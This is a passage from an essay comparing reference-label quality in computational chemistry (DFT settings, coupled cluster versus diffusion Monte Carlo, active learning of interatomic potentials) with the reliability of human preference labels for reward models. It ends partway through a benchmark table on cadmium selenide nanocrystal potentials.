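New software can change the results, but chemists can record which version they used and run it again. In *High-quality, high-information datasets for universal atomistic machine learning*, Malosso, Bigi and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset covering 102 elements. A bug in one version of their program distorted the values for mechanical stress, but not for energies or forces, so they recomputed a subset of the structures with a later version.

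Different DFT programs can also agree closely. A 2016 comparison found very good agreement between the mainstream programs on 71 crystals of pure elements. They had not agreed that well a decade earlier, so DFT became a shared reference partly through years of work on the programs. *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (Bosoni, Beal and colleagues, 2023) cross-checked two programs on 960 crystals, ten for each element from hydrogen to curium, and used the results to test and improve nine faster methods.

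### Numerical errors in the reference

Programs give the same answer only when their settings are strict enough. Many build the electrons' wavefunctions out of simple waves and leave out those above a chosen cut-off energy. A higher cut-off gives a more exact answer but takes longer. *Dyna-Mat* (2026), a benchmark for learned potentials, found errors of more than 5 meV per atom when the cut-off was below 400 eV, and less than 2 meV per atom when it was 700 eV.

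Strict settings require a lot of computation. *Application-specific machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) computed beryllium at six levels of precision, and the highest took about 100 times as much computation as the lowest. For lead telluride, *Harmonic origin of local symmetry breaking in PbTe revealed using machine-learned potentials* (2026) reports that generating enough training data with fully converged forces would take too much computation.

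Chemists therefore accept some numerical error in their datasets, but it can be larger than they expect. Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, checked several widely used molecular datasets. The forces on an isolated molecule must add up to zero, or the molecule would accelerate with nothing pushing it. In several of the datasets, the forces on many of the molecules did not add up to zero. Kuryla and colleagues then recomputed the forces for 1,000 random arrangements from each of four datasets, using the same version of DFT but stricter settings.

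| Dataset | Share with a net force below 1 meV/Å per atom | Typical force error (root mean square, meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| ANI-1x (larger version of its calculations) | 0.1% | 33.2 |
| Transition1x | 60.8% | 26.9 |
| AIMNet2 | 42.8% | 4.8 |
| SPICE | 98.6% | 1.7 |

A few outliers account for most of the error in Transition1x. Without them, the error falls to 4.0. Across the datasets, the errors came mainly from a shortcut for computing integrals in older versions of one program and from grids that were too coarse. With strict settings, two programs differed by only 1.5 meV/Å on the SPICE arrangements.

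The best general-purpose potentials have force errors as low as 10 meV/Å, so an error of 33 meV/Å in the reference matters. On ANI-1x, a potential that predicted the exact DFT forces would appear wrong by 33 meV/Å, while one that had learned the dataset's errors would score better. Rerunning the old program with the same settings wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would give the same wrong forces.

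Some numerical errors do less harm. *Insights into CO dimerization at electrified Cu interfaces* (2025) found that stopping calculations early made some forces inaccurate, but that potentials trained on them seemed partly robust to the errors when tested against stricter calculations.

### One arrangement with two energies

A DFT program starts from a guess about the electrons and improves it until it stops changing. In magnetic materials, different guesses can lead to different final states. *Equivariant Many-body Message Passing Interatomic Potentials for Magnetic Materials* (2026) gives the example of a crystal of terbium, antimony and platinum with three atoms in its repeating unit. The calculation ended at −16.55 eV when it started from the nearly non-magnetic state recorded in a public dataset, and at −21.84 eV when it started from a strongly magnetic state that a learned potential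 had predicted.

The difference is 1.8 eV per atom, whereas fitted potentials usually have errors of a few tens of meV at most. The same dataset contains similar crystals in the magnetic state. A potential whose only inputs are the positions and elements of the atoms therefore has to fit contradictory labels.

Other materials cause similar trouble. *A systematic study of the local minima in L(S)DA+U* (2018) describes how the result of one DFT variant depends on the starting guess. *Structure and dynamics of the magnetite(001)/water interface from molecular dynamics simulations* (2024) reports that some calculations for magnetite in contact with water reached the right magnetic state but gave wrong forces. The researchers noticed the subtlest cases only because a committee of learned potentials predicted different forces.

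Malosso and colleagues filtered out suspicious labels before training their final potential. They trained a preliminary potential and discarded arrangements where its energy error was more than three times its predicted uncertainty, which removed about 21,000 of 384,000 (5.5%). They also left magnetism out of all their calculations to keep them internally consistent, though this makes some of the energies less accurate.

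A developer could filter human labels in the same way, but would risk losing sound judgements that the reward model failed to predict. A chemist who doubts a discarded label can check it by rerunning the calculation. Stricter settings bring the result closer to a single limit, and DFT defines the energy of an arrangement of atoms as the lowest that any state of its electrons can have. By that definition, −21.84 eV is a better answer than −16.55 eV. There may be a still lower state that nobody has found, but the correct energy does not depend on anyone finding it.

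### How often annotators agree

Two annotators choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs. *TaP* (2025) reports that its human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, compared with 60% to 75% elsewhere. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found agreement of around 80% on answers to legal questions among annotators who followed detailed criteria.

Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability q. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

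agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 60% then means that each annotator is right about 72% of the time, and agreement of 80% means about 89%. But if half the annotators always prefer short answers and the other half detailed ones, random pairs will agree only about half the time, even though nobody has made a mistake.

High agreement can also be misleading. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators gave the same answer to one question 97.75% of the time, but both nearly always gave the usual answer, so they would be expected to agree 97.77% of the time by chance. When they picked every acceptable reply to a request, their selections matched exactly in only 62.0% of 400 situations.

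The format of the question also affects how much people agree. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that people judging aesthetic quality agreed more when they compared two items than when they rated each from 1 to 5. Some of the disagreement in the ratings came from differences in how people used the scale. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

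### Asking the same person twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on personal information about them, and the other didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

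Judgements that one response was "much better" held up 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a difference in this direction, because a wider gap in score should make a choice more reliable, but with so few comparisons, chance could also explain it. The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgements.

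People can also agree with themselves much more than with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they later saw some pairs again in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) found a smaller gap. People's judgements of images correlated at 0.79 with their own judgements from five months earlier, and at 0.67 with other people's. Neither study measured preferences between chatbot answers.

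*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for inconsistency in two datasets of human ratings. In one, an annotator rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The exchange was a user saying hello and a chatbot offering to help. It is hard to see what opinion those ratings could express.

They also tested the effect of wording, with three pairs of prompts that they judged to have the same meaning. Annotators had rated how harmful each prompt was, and in 16.7% of 281 cases the same person's ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another request for much the same thing. Three pairs are too few to show how common such effects are.

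A person's answer may also change because the world has changed. The annotator who preferred Cyril Ramaphosa to Jacob Zuma as the name of South Africa's president would presumably have chosen Zuma in 2017, when he still held the office. A developer can't rerun last year's annotator the way a chemist can rerun an old program. To tell a lasting change from ordinary inconsistency, the developer would have to repeat some questions within a session and again months later.

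### Nine judges and a bias they share

Collecting more labels is a good remedy for independent mistakes. Suppose nine judges each have a 70% chance of picking the better response. The majority is right if at least five of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ (9 choose k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

which comes to 90%. With 25 judges, it is 98%.

Now suppose the pair is a confident wrong answer and a hesitant correct one, and the confidence impresses judges so much that each has only a 30% chance of choosing correctly. The majority of nine judges is then right 10% of the time, and the majority of 25 only 2% of the time. If one pair in ten is like this, even a very large panel can get at most about 90% of its majority verdicts right.

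Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency is linked to a bias. The more consistent half of the annotators in their harm dataset rated 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. This suggests that inconsistent ratings don't just scatter around everyone else's average. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale could explain part of the link. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

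### Disagreement without mistakes

Annotators may disagree because they value different things. One may want a chatbot not to take sides on abortion, while another may find that evasive. Taking the majority's verdict would hide this disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead keeps the fraction of annotators who preferred each response. Many open datasets can't supply that fraction, because only one person judged each response.

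Other disagreements arise because the question is ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each might answer consistently, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the ambiguity. The developer should then write a clearer question, but if the annotators' values really differ, the developer has to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

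Differences in values can also leave a group without any single ranking. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as follows:

- Annotator 1: A, B, C
- Annotator 2: B, C, A
- Annotator 3: C, A, B

Three annotators can each rank responses A, B and C consistently while their majority preferences form a cycle: two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can represent a group's preferences only if they contain no such cycle. In this example, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair when the real split is two to one. Collecting more labels from the same population won't improve the fit.

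One person who weighs several criteria could produce the same pattern, for example by choosing whichever response is better on two of accuracy, clarity and brevity. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on sets of three measures, such as accuracy and speed, and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard exam. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings. Neither paper measured how often human annotators' choices contain cycles.

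### Two readings of an inconsistent label

On one reading, each person has a true preference, and every label is a noisy measurement of it. Liu and colleagues treat reward modelling this way, as estimating a hidden utility. Reward-model error is then the gap between the learned and true score differences, and some of the apparent error comes from noise in the labels.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allows a rough estimate of how much. Its reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices correctly, while people repeated such choices 73.9% of the time. If each choice matches the person's true preference with probability q, the earlier formula gives q ≈ 85%, so even a perfect reward model would match only 85% of the labels. If the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators', its score of 72.8% means that it identifies the true preference about 83% of the time. (This ignores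 any pairs that people judged to be about equal the second time.)

On the other reading, people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of evidence for this from psychology and survey research. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate. They may choose A over B but rate B higher. On several political issues, the same people's answers at different times were almost unrelated.

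If that is right, the 85% in the calculation above doesn't describe anything real, because there is no hidden preference for the labels to match. A developer can still fit a reward model to the choices that particular people make when given a particular wording, order and format. Reward-model error is then the failure to predict those choices, and the error figure applies only to that way of asking.

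Chemists face a version of this problem. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) notes that datasets built with different but equally reasonable DFT settings are each consistent but may not be compatible, so an error measured against one may not apply to another. When the difference is numerical, however, chemists know that the stricter calculation is closer to the converged result. There is no such rule for choosing between the answers people give when a question says "90% survive" and when it says "10% die". More time and information might improve people's judgements, but their preferences might still depend on which wording they heard first.

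Defenders of the hidden-preference reading can reply that a better noise model would handle these inconsistencies, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability separately. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. They would discard a rating with no opinion behind it, but a rating that depends on the wording still contains information if the wording stays the same. They accept that if someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. The remaining dispute is whether the variation reflects things the person cares about or irrelevant details such as which answer came first. Developers could begin to find out by repeating a small share of their questions with the wording and answer order changed.

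The hidden-preference reading probably works well when one response is clearly better, as when only one of two answers gets a sum right. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many RLHF comparisons are of this kind. The reading is much less convincing for questions about harm, politics or tone. There, two developers who ask for preferences in different but reasonable ways may disagree about whether training has improved the policy or overoptimised it, and collecting more labels wouldn't settle which of them is right.

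## Chains of imperfect references

A developer who doubts a crowd of annotators can ask an expert, much as a chemist who doubts DFT can run coupled cluster. Premise 5 of the argument from analogy depends on being able to rank the reference's own errors and correct them at a higher level. Ordering judges by cost allows this only if the costlier judge is closer to the right answer and there is some way to tell.

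### What puts quantum methods in order

Semi-empirical methods need the least computation of the quantum methods because they replace most of the difficult calculations with simple formulas fitted to data. Versions of DFT, which chemists call functionals, need more. The simplest functionals use only the electron density at each point, while more complex functionals also use its slope or include a term from wavefunction theory.

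Coupled cluster starts from a single arrangement of electrons in orbitals and adds corrections for groups of two, three or more electrons jumping into empty orbitals together. The usual version, CCSD(T), treats single and double jumps fully and estimates the effect of triple ones. Diffusion Monte Carlo instead simulates random walkers whose distribution settles into the shape of the wavefunction.

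All these methods are meant to compute the same number, the lowest energy that the Schrödinger equation allows for a given arrangement of nuclei. If two of them disagree, at least one is wrong. Coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo would both give the exact answer if taken far enough, as Lambie, López Ríos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo*.

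For small molecules, chemists can see coupled cluster converge. *Benchmarking distinguishable cluster methods to platinum standard CCSDT(Q) non covalent interaction energies* (2025) compares CCSD(T) with CCSDT(Q), which treats triple jumps fully and estimates quadruple ones. The attraction between two water molecules changes by 0.0025 kcal/mol, and the attraction between two formaldehyde molecules by 0.036 kcal/mol. Both changes are well below 1 kcal/mol (43 meV), an error chemists usually count as small. But CCSDT(Q)'s computing time grows with the ninth power of the system's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 512 times as long.

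Even here, the order of accuracy is certain only in the limit, and a step that takes more computation can give a worse result. CCSDT, which treats triple jumps fully and ignores quadruple ones, takes more computation than CCSD(T) but regularly does worse on pairs of molecules. CCSD(T) exaggerates the effect of triple jumps, and in small molecules this roughly makes up for the missing quadruple ones.

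DFT has no such limit, because no known series of functionals approaches the exact functional step by step. More complex functionals usually do better on average, but one may do worse than a simpler one for a particular material. Chemists therefore rank functionals by comparing their results with coupled-cluster calculations or experiments.

An experiment can reveal an error that every computational method shares, because it measures nature instead of solving an equation. But experimental results are often hard to compare with calculations. Lambie and colleagues explain that a calculated interaction energy describes two rigid molecules at absolute zero in empty space. A measurement includes the effects of heat and solvent, and removing them introduces new errors.

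### Learning the difference between two levels

Coupled cluster is too slow to label a large dataset, so chemists use a small number of its results to correct a large number of cheaper ones. In delta-learning, a network learns only the difference between two levels:

E_high ≈ E_low + Δ_learned

Suppose a chemist has DFT energies for two molecules at three separations, but coupled-cluster energies at only the first and last. The energies are invented and given in kcal/mol.

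| Separation (Å) | DFT | Coupled cluster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3.8 | −3.2 | −3.65 (unknown to the chemist) | −0.45 |
| 4.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | −0.3 |

A straight line through the two known coupled-cluster energies gives −2.1 at 3.8 Å, which is wrong by 1.55. A straight line through the two known differences between coupled cluster and DFT gives −0.4. Adding that to the DFT energy gives −3.6, which is wrong by only 0.05. The DFT curve already includes the energy minimum, so the remaining correction is small and smooth. If DFT converges to the wrong magnetic state at one arrangement and the right one at the next, the difference jumps and this advantage disappears.

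In *Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields*, Gardner, Schulz and colleagues (2025) note that the main drawback is still having to run the less compute-intensive method for every new arrangement of atoms. If that method is DFT, the simulation is no faster than DFT.

The alternative is to pretrain a network on the labels that take less compute to produce and then refine it on those that take more, so that only the network runs in the simulation. Smith, Nebgen and colleagues did this in 2019 with a potential called ANI-1ccx, which *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) credits with coupled-cluster accuracy on molecules of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. According to *Transfer learning for chemically accurate interatomic neural network potentials* (2022), the DFT dataset used for pretraining has 4,956,005 arrangements, with energies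 and forces, while the coupled-cluster dataset has 489,571, with energies only.

Gardner and colleagues measured how much pretraining helps. They used the arrangements from the smaller dataset, which have both kinds of label, and split them by chemical formula so that no formula in the test set appeared in training. Compared with no pretraining, pretraining on 174,000 DFT labels cut the error by 92% when there were 1,000 coupled-cluster labels and by 70% when there were 100,000. A network pretrained on 45,000 DFT labels and then trained on 1,000 coupled-cluster labels was more accurate than one trained on 10,000 DFT labels and 100,000 coupled-cluster labels.

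They also found that what a network learns in pretraining is specific to the method that produced the labels, so refining it means adjusting the whole network, not just its last layer. It is less clear how many easily computed labels to use for pretraining. *Transfer learning for chemically accurate interatomic neural network potentials* advises no more than about ten times the number of compute-intensive labels when those are scarce, while Gardner and colleagues still saw gains at 174 times, with a different network design.

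A developer could copy either method by pretraining a reward model on a million crowd comparisons and refining it on a few thousand from experts, or by learning the difference between crowd and expert judgements. The reward model would very probably get better at predicting experts, but that is an improvement only if the experts are closer to the right answer than the crowd is.

### Two trusted methods that disagree

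Coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo agree well on small molecules, and chemists have used both to check DFT. *Interactions between Large Molecules* (Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues, 2020) compared them on eight complexes of 48 to 132 atoms, using about 1.7 million hours of processor time. The two methods agreed to within 0.5 kcal/mol on five complexes, after allowing for their error bars, but differed by at least 1.5, 2.9 and 8.3 kcal/mol on the other three.

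The largest gap was for a buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms, inside a molecular ring. Coupled cluster gave a binding energy of −41.7 kcal/mol and Monte Carlo gave −31.1. At room temperature, even the minimum difference of 8.3 kcal/mol changes the predicted strength of binding by a factor of about a million.

The disagreement also affects how chemists judge DFT, the level below. Al-Hamdani and colleagues tested two versions of DFT with different corrections for long-range attraction. One closely matched Monte Carlo and the other matched coupled cluster, so a chemist with only one reference would have wrongly concluded that the version matching it was better.

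Chemists could investigate the dispute because they know each method's approximations and can remove or tighten them one at a time. In *Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules*, Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues (2024) recomputed a pair of coronene molecules, flat sheets of seven carbon rings, without the shortcuts that earlier coupled-cluster calculations had used for distant electrons. The result barely changed, so the shortcuts weren't causing the disagreement. They then replaced CCSD(T)'s estimate of triple jumps, which leaves out a term that weakens the interaction in large, easily polarised molecules. The new version, CCSD(cT), came much closer to the Monte Carlo result.

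Lambie and colleagues found the opposite fault in two small hydrogen-bonded systems. Diffusion Monte Carlo relies on nodes, the places where the wavefunction changes sign, which are set in advance from an approximate wavefunction. For a pair of acetic acid molecules, it gave −20.13 kcal/mol with nodes from the usual approximation, against −19.52 for coupled cluster. With better nodes, it gave −19.65 ± 0.14, which agrees with coupled cluster.

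In *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems*, Fishman, Martin and Boese (2026) returned to the coronene pair. The table gives their estimates alongside the earlier ones, converted to kcal/mol.

| Method | Interaction energy of two coronene molecules |
|---|---|
| CCSD(T) | −20.7 ± 0.2 |
| CCSDT(Q), estimated | −19.9 ± 0.3 |
| CCSD(cT), from Schäfer and colleagues | −19.3 ± 0.5 |
| CCSDT, estimated | −18.9 ± 0.4 |
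| Diffusion Monte Carlo, from Al-Hamdani and colleagues | −18.1 ± 0.8 |

CCSD(cT) is designed to approximate CCSDT, which leaves out quadruple jumps. When Fishman and colleagues include an estimate of those jumps, the result moves back towards CCSD(T), so part of the agreement between CCSD(cT) and Monte Carlo may be accidental. They suspect that the nodes explain most of the remaining gap. But their estimate for quadruple jumps comes from a different stack of molecules, because the direct calculation is too large to run.

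*High-performance parallel implementation of high-order coupled-cluster theories* (2026) finds that the corrections beyond CCSD(T) grow substantially from a pair of benzene molecules to a pair of naphthalene molecules, so agreement on small molecules is a poor guide to larger ones. *Brueckner Orbitals in Local Pair Natural Orbital Coupled-Cluster Theory* (2026) still calls the dispute an "ongoing controversy".

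The dispute hardly matters for most learned potentials. The gap of 2.6 kcal/mol for the coronene pair is 1.6 meV for each of its 72 atoms, which is less than the usual error of the fit. The dispute does matter for working out how strongly two large molecules bind. Chemists can't be sure which reference is right in that case, but they agree that a more complete solution of the same equation would settle it.

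### Errors that only an experiment reveals

A learned potential inherits the errors of its reference method, and held-out data can't reveal them because the same method produced the test labels. Hänseroth and Dreßler found that a potential from ILMlip, a family of fast universal potentials, underestimated the densities of molten alkali chlorides by 11 to 18%. They attribute part of the error to the training data, which was computed with the PBE functional without a correction for the weak attraction between distant electrons. PBE is known to underestimate the densities of these liquids. Yet the same potential predicted the melting point of table salt to within about 20 K of the measured 1,074 K, so accuracy on one property is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

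Experiments can also correct a potential. In *Accurate machine learning force fields via experimental and simulation data fusion*, Röcken and Zavadlav (2023) trained a potential for titanium on 5,704 DFT calculations. Its predictions differed from measured values by an average of 6% for the bulk modulus (resistance to compression), 24% for the shear modulus (resistance to shearing) and 9% for Poisson's ratio (how much the metal narrows when stretched).

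They then alternated between two kinds of training. One fitted DFT energies and forces as before. The other ran a simulation, computed titanium's elastic constants from it, and adjusted the network to bring them closer to measured values at four temperatures. All three errors fell below 3% on average over 22 temperatures between 4 and 973 K. Eighteen of those temperatures were not used in the fit, but the test still covered the same kind of property.

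The average force error against held-out DFT data rose from 62 to 77 meV/Å. *Refining Machine Learning Potentials through Thermodynamic Theory of Phase Transitions* (2025) reports a similar rise, from 69 to 84 meV/Å, after a titanium potential was corrected with measurements of which crystal form is stable. Both potentials got worse by the usual test, so a chemist with DFT as the only reference would have rejected changes that brought the simulations closer to real titanium.

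Röcken and Zavadlav also tried finishing the training on experimental data alone. That potential matched the elastic constants even better, but its energies were off by 385 meV per atom. Elastic constants depend on how the energy changes, not on its absolute value, so the experimental data did not prevent all the energies from shifting together.

### From crowd workers to panels

A comparable chain for human feedback might start with a crowd worker who spends a minute on each pair of responses. Next would come a trained annotator with written guidelines, then a subject expert, then an expert with several hours and a search engine, then a panel of experts who discuss the case. The last step would be what happens when someone acts on the answer. (Some developers add AI graders to the chain.)

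Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) compared two of these levels for machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators, who could see the whole document, marked and classified the errors in the output of leading systems. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic measures of quality matched the professionals' judgements better than the crowd workers did.

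This is good evidence that a higher level can correct a lower one. Both groups were trying to judge whether a translation was good, and a professional can point to the word the system got wrong. A developer who trained on the crowd's ratings would have inherited its mistakes, and held-out ratings from the same crowd wouldn't have revealed them.

Experts and ordinary users don't always want the same thing, however. If the users who preferred OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update were trying to judge honesty, the expert testers who had doubts about it corrected them. If the users were reporting which answers they enjoyed, they made no mistake, and the testers were answering a different question. The difference between two levels of judge therefore has two parts:

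expert score − crowd score = correction of mistakes + difference in aims

In quantum chemistry the second part is zero, because every method approximates the same energy. In human feedback, delta-learning would fit the sum of the two parts without separating them. Suppose a patient prefers a short answer about a rash and a doctor prefers a long one. The patient would probably switch to the long answer on learning that the short one omits a dangerous cause, but probably not if the doctor only prefers the long one for its technical terms.

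To estimate the two parts, a developer could show the lower-level judges what the expert noticed and ask them to judge again. Those who change their minds were probably mistaken by their own standards, and those who don't may have different aims. The estimate would be rough, since people may defer to an expert's title or fail to follow a sound explanation.

### More discussion without convergence

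A panel that discusses a case seems like the natural reference to place just below outcomes in the chain, and discussion does find the right answer on some problems. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students a well-known logic puzzle about which cards they must turn over to test a rule. Of the students working alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of groups. Someone who sees the answer to such a puzzle can demonstrate it to the others.

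Discussion had a different effect in *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), in which Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied more than 500 mock juries. Jurors decided individually how severely a company should be punished, then deliberated. The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median juror's figure before discussion, and deliberation made the awards more erratic. When juries used a rating scale instead of dollars, discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower.

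These results don't show whether the juries' verdicts were better than the individual jurors'. Discussion changed the awards, but there was no correct award to compare them with. Going from CCSD(T) to CCSDT can also move a result away from the right answer, but a chemist can discover this by going further up the series. A developer who adds more people or more hours to a panel has no guarantee that its verdicts will converge, or that a second panel with the same evidence would reach the same ones.

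### Outcomes as a check on experts

A defender of premise 5 can reply that many judgements are tested against outside evidence. Doctors once commonly gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in full in 1991, randomly assigned patients to two of these drugs or to a placebo. After about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Before the trial, a panel of cardiologists comparing two answers about treatment might well have preferred the one that recommended the drugs.

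Forecasts can be checked too. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One result proves little, but over hundreds of questions the score shows which forecasters to trust, whatever their reputation. A developer can also check code by running it.

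The reply is right about these areas, where premise 5 is much stronger than it is for feedback in general. But measuring outcomes is slow and noisy compared with running a quantum calculation. The heart trial needed about 1,500 patients to settle one question about treatment, while a reward model has to score thousands of different responses. Someone must also choose which outcome counts. If a treatment lengthens life but makes it more painful, whether it succeeds depends on that choice.

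For many other requests, no later event shows whether the answer was right, such as whether a eulogy struck the right tone or whether a chatbot should have taken sides on abortion. Even in medicine, outcome data can correct only what they measure, as experiments did for titanium. A reward model could learn from patients' survival data which treatments work, but not how a chatbot should respond to a patient who understands the odds and still refuses treatment.

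## Buying new labels where the model is unsure

When a learned potential is applied to unfamiliar arrangements of atoms, chemists usually turn to active learning, using the model's uncertainty to choose which new cases to calculate with DFT. Under premise 6, developers can do the same, because new labels are available at a known cost wherever they are needed to improve the fit. This is largely true of DFT labels. People can also give a verdict on almost any pair of responses, but each verdict contains little information, and the verdicts get worse as the responses get harder to judge.

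### Pausing a simulation to run DFT

The most direct form of active learning works on the fly, while the simulation is running. As Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026) describe it in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, a review of more than seventy studies, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Fit a potential to a few DFT calculations and start a simulation with it.
2. At each step, estimate how uncertain the potential is about the current arrangement of atoms.
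3. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, carry on.
4. If it is above the threshold, pause the simulation, run DFT on that arrangement and add the result to the training data.
5. Refit the potential and resume.

One measure of uncertainty is the extrapolation grade. It suits potentials that compute an atom's energy as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the atom's surroundings. Suppose a potential has two features, and the training data contains the surroundings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Drawn as arrows, these span a square of area 1. Replacing one of them with the arrow for new surroundings multiplies the area by some factor, and the grade is the larger of the two possible factors. For (0.5, 0.5) the grade is 0.5, and for (3, 1) it is 3. Real potentials have many more features, so the grade compares volumes instead of areas.

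The grade also limits how much the potential magnifies its errors. Because the energy is a weighted sum, the prediction for (3, 1) is three times the prediction for (1, 0) plus the prediction for (0, 1). A 1 meV error on (1, 0) therefore contributes 3 meV to the error on (3, 1).

A grade above 1 therefore means the potential is extrapolating. Above about 10, Chepkasov and colleagues call an arrangement "too extreme to be trusted, even temporarily", so a simulation shouldn't continue through it. Between those values, the choice of threshold is a compromise between fewer DFT calculations and smaller errors. In one test, raising it from 1 to 11 cut the number of DFT calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical force error stayed at about 15 meV/Å, though the largest error rose.

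Podryabinkin and Shapeev, who introduced the extrapolation grade for such potentials, compared it with running DFT at fixed intervals. (Shapeev also co-wrote the review.) They simulated 128 lithium atoms at the melting temperature. Adding a DFT calculation every 100 steps took 1,500 calculations and extended the time before failure from 15 to 150 picoseconds. With the extrapolation grade, about 50 calculations were enough to simulate half a microsecond without failure.

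### Choosing from a pool

A chemist can also let the simulations finish and then choose a batch of arrangements to label. *AiiDA-TrainsPot* (Bidoggia, Manko and colleagues, 2026) automates this method. By default, it runs 20 simulations of 10 nanoseconds each and saves an arrangement every nanosecond, giving about 200 candidates per round. It sends a candidate to DFT if the predictions of a committee of potentials differ too much. In each round, it also compares the committee's disagreement with the actual errors against DFT and adjusts the threshold accordingly.

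Working from a pool lets a chemist skip near-duplicates and run many DFT calculations at once. But a simulation may go wrong early and fill the pool with atomic arrangements that no real material would adopt.

Neither method can label an arrangement that the simulation never reaches. Zou, Birks and colleagues point out in *Stein Kernelized Molecular Dynamics for Active Learning of Interatomic Potentials* (2026) that an ordinary simulation can stay near one energy minimum for a long time, so its arrangements are much alike and better selection among them doesn't help. Some researchers therefore add a force that pushes the atoms towards arrangements where the potential is uncertain. In acetylacetone, this produced 90 proton transfers in half a nanosecond, while an ordinary simulation at the same temperature produced none.

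### Savings and biased data

Chepkasov and colleagues report that on-the-fly training sometimes needs fewer than 100 DFT calculations for well-behaved elements and small molecules. Active learning often reduces the number of calculations about tenfold for potentials made for a single system. One potential for silver iodide needed only 39 calculations. In later simulations of 10,976 atoms, it reproduced the sudden increase in silver's mobility near 420 K.

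The review also gives reasons for caution. Active learning deliberately collects unusual arrangements, so its data doesn't represent the arrangements the potential will be used on. Tests on such data can make the potential seem to generalise better than it does. Some of the selected arrangements are too distorted to be relevant to the chemist's question, and in at least one case random selection produced a better potential. There is no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random baseline.

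A potential can have a low test error and still need new labels. In a test on 112 materials, potentials with very small errors still got rare events qualitatively wrong for about 9% of the materials. The potential for copper iodide missed a real energy valley, and the one for a silver gallium selenide predicted a valley that doesn't exist. Adding about 300 more DFT calculations, chosen where uncertainty was high but energies were not implausibly high, corrected both kinds of mistake.

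### Five potentials for a cadmium selenide nanocrystal

New labels don't always stabilise an unstable potential. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals*, Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues (2026) trained five designs on the same 1,000 DFT calculations for a 149-atom cadmium selenide nanocrystal with chlorine on its surface. They ran each potential for up to a nanosecond at 300 K and flagged arrangements where the predictions of ten versions of the design differed or the forces were implausibly large. They then ran DFT on a varied selection of these arrangements and retrained.

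| Design | Held-out force error (meV/Å) | DFT calculations added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro | 12 | 95 | Still unstable |
| MACE | 24 | 34 | Completed the nanosecond |
| NequIP | 28 | 0 | Completed the nanosecond |
| PaiNN | 34 | 100 | Still unstable |
| SchNet | 89 | Repeated rounds | Failed within 40 picoseconds |

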